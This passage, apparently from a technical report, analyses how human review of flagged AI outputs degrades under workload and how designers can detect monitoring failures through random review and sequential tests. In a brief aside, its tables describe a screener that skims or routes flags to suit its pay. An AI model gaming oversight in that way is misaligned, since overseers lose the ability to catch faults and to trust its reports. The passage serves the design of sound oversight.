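### When the reviewer has too much to read

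We have assumed that a flagged output receives the same care however many others are waiting. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, had a language model score their risk, and varied the score above which a person had to approve an action. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to its capacity, after which its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

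Sending more actions to the reviewer improves safety up to a point, then reduces it. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through. When the policy sent every action, 39% got through. With a capacity of 10, 56% got through at the best rate and 69% when the reviewer received every action.

As Turan states, this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the study contains no data on human fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is some evidence that care declines, but not that it follows the assumed curve.

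Even a reviewer who doesn't tire may have reason to check less carefully when work piles up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model tasks that arrive at random and wait for human attention. The average wait is

[*U* / (1 − *U*)] × [(1 + *V*) / 2] × average time per task,

where *U* is the share of the team's capacity in use and *V* measures how much the time per task varies. If the reviewers in the running example can handle 1,000 outputs a day, an increase in flags from 670 to 950 makes the average wait about nine times as long. With 1,470 flags, the queue grows by 470 outputs a day and never clears.

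Each minute spent on one task delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer should therefore check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κ*K*),

where θ is the cost of delaying other work, κ is how quickly checking finds errors and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. Above that threshold, the best time to spend on a draft with error probability *p* is (1/κ) ln(κ*Kp*/θ).

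In the paper's numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. By the same formula, the time spent on a draft with a 50% chance of error falls from about 0.77 hours to 0.21. The reviewer therefore checks less carefully when the drafts get worse. This is a theoretical result about a rational reviewer, and the paper doesn't test it on people.

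Suppose the reviewers in the running example can read 1,000 outputs a day carefully, and that above this number the share of faults they recognise falls in proportion to the time they have for each output. With a 1% threshold, they would receive 1,470 outputs containing 192 faults and recognise only about 131. With a 2% threshold, they would receive 670 outputs containing 180 faults and recognise them all. The lower threshold was better when review was reliable, but here it would leave about 49 more faults undetected each day.

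The designer should therefore add the cost of displacing another review to the $10 price of a review. If the reviewers can handle 1,000 outputs a day, the last outputs they have room for are odd ones, and reviewing one saves $5 after the cost of the review. An extra flag displaces one of these reviews, so the threshold should be ($10 + $5) / $1,000, or 1.5%. For the same reason, a screener that does its own routing should be penalized more for a false flag when the queue is long.

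A hard limit on reviews can be expensive when the producer makes more faults than usual. If it made 600 faults instead of 200, a classifier with the usual hit and false-flag rates would flag 1,010 outputs, including 540 of the faults. If only 670 of those outputs could be reviewed, with no way to rank them by suspicion, reviewers would catch about 358 faults. The limit would save $3,400 in reviews but let through another 182 faults, at a cost of $182,000. A pipeline with a hard limit therefore needs a plan for the overflow, such as calling in more reviewers or holding back flagged outputs until someone has read them.

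### Comparing the designs

The designer can also combine fixed routing with the screener's judgment. The pipeline reviews every output above the threshold and a random share of the rest, and the screener can flag more outputs for review but can't remove any. This could help catch new kinds of faults. In *Escalate or Close*, the rule-based first stage gave most requests of one attack type the same zero score as harmless traffic, and the cascade caught only 29% of that type.

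| Design | What the designer needs to observe | How it fails | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only cascade | Scores, with verdicts on flags and random passes | New faults get low scores, or someone installs a worse classifier | Scores no longer match fault rates, and random review exposes more misses |
| Screener with discretion | Flags and verdicts, plus the screener's error rates and cost of effort | The screener skims, or routes to suit its pay | The flag rate falls, and random review exposes more misses |
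| Mixed design | Scores and the screener's own flags, recorded separately | The screener relies on the classifier and stops reading | Extra flags dwindle or merely follow the scores |

Motivating the screener is harder in a mixed design because the classifier has already caught the easy faults. In the running example, only 8 of the remaining 8,530 outputs are faulty, so the smallest bonus that makes careful reading worthwhile rises from $5.88 to about $125. Even if the screener caught 90% of those faults at the usual false-flag rate, the designer would save only about $2,000 a day before paying any rent. The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to find. It would be cheaper to ask for extra flags only on kinds of output the classifier has rarely seen.

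Score-only cascades remove the need to reward judgment, but they fail when the scores are wrong in a new way. The designer may not be able to detect this failure from the flag log alone. The next table starts with the 1% threshold and shows what the designer would see after several changes, with 5% random review. The confirmed share is the proportion of flagged outputs that turn out to be faulty. In the last row, a screener with discretion reads half of the outputs and passes the rest unread.

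| What happened | Flags a day | Confirmed share | Misses exposed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,470 | 13% | 0.4 |
| The producer makes half as many faults | 1,387 | 7% | 0.2 |
| Half of the faults are of a new kind, and the classifier flags 10% of those | 1,384 | 8% | 4.7 |
| Someone raises the threshold to 2% | 670 | 27% | 1.0 |
| The vendor switches to the weak model | 1,120 | 13% | 3.0 |
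| The screener reads only half of the outputs | 735 | 13% | 5.2 |

The second and third rows have almost the same flag log, but the producer has improved in one and the pipeline misses 94 faults a day in the other. Random review clearly distinguishes the two cases within days. In the last two rows, the reviewer confirms the usual share of flags, so a designer who watched only that share would notice nothing.

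When a frozen threshold is applied to new data, *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends measuring budget drift (the system uses more computation than planned) separately from calibration drift (it no longer meets its risk target). A pipeline that reviews a fixed number of outputs can't show budget drift, so its designer has to watch the confirmed share and the exposed misses instead. Score bands help to locate the problem. If outputs scored between 20% and 30% are now faulty only 10% of the time, the scores need recalibrating even if the total number of flags hasn't changed.

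The designer can test whether misses have increased with a sequential test, which weighs the evidence after each review. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the share of faults among the passes is still 0.1% or has risen to 0.5%. Each fault found adds 1.61 to a score, and each sound output subtracts 0.004. With a 5% chance of error either way, the designer raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.94 and concludes that nothing has changed if it reaches −2.94. Two faults among the first 70 reviews would trigger the alarm. About 730 sound outputs in a row would end the test with no rise found, and reviewing that many takes nearly nine days if the pipeline reviews 1% of the passes.

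*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test by adding a cheap AI judge. For each output, the procedure chooses the AI judge, a human, or a human check after the AI's verdict. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only humans and using only the AI. The designer needs to know the judge's error rates or estimate them from outputs that both the judge and a human have checked. In a screening pipeline, the judge should also be a different model from the screener, because the screener has already given low scores to every output it passed.
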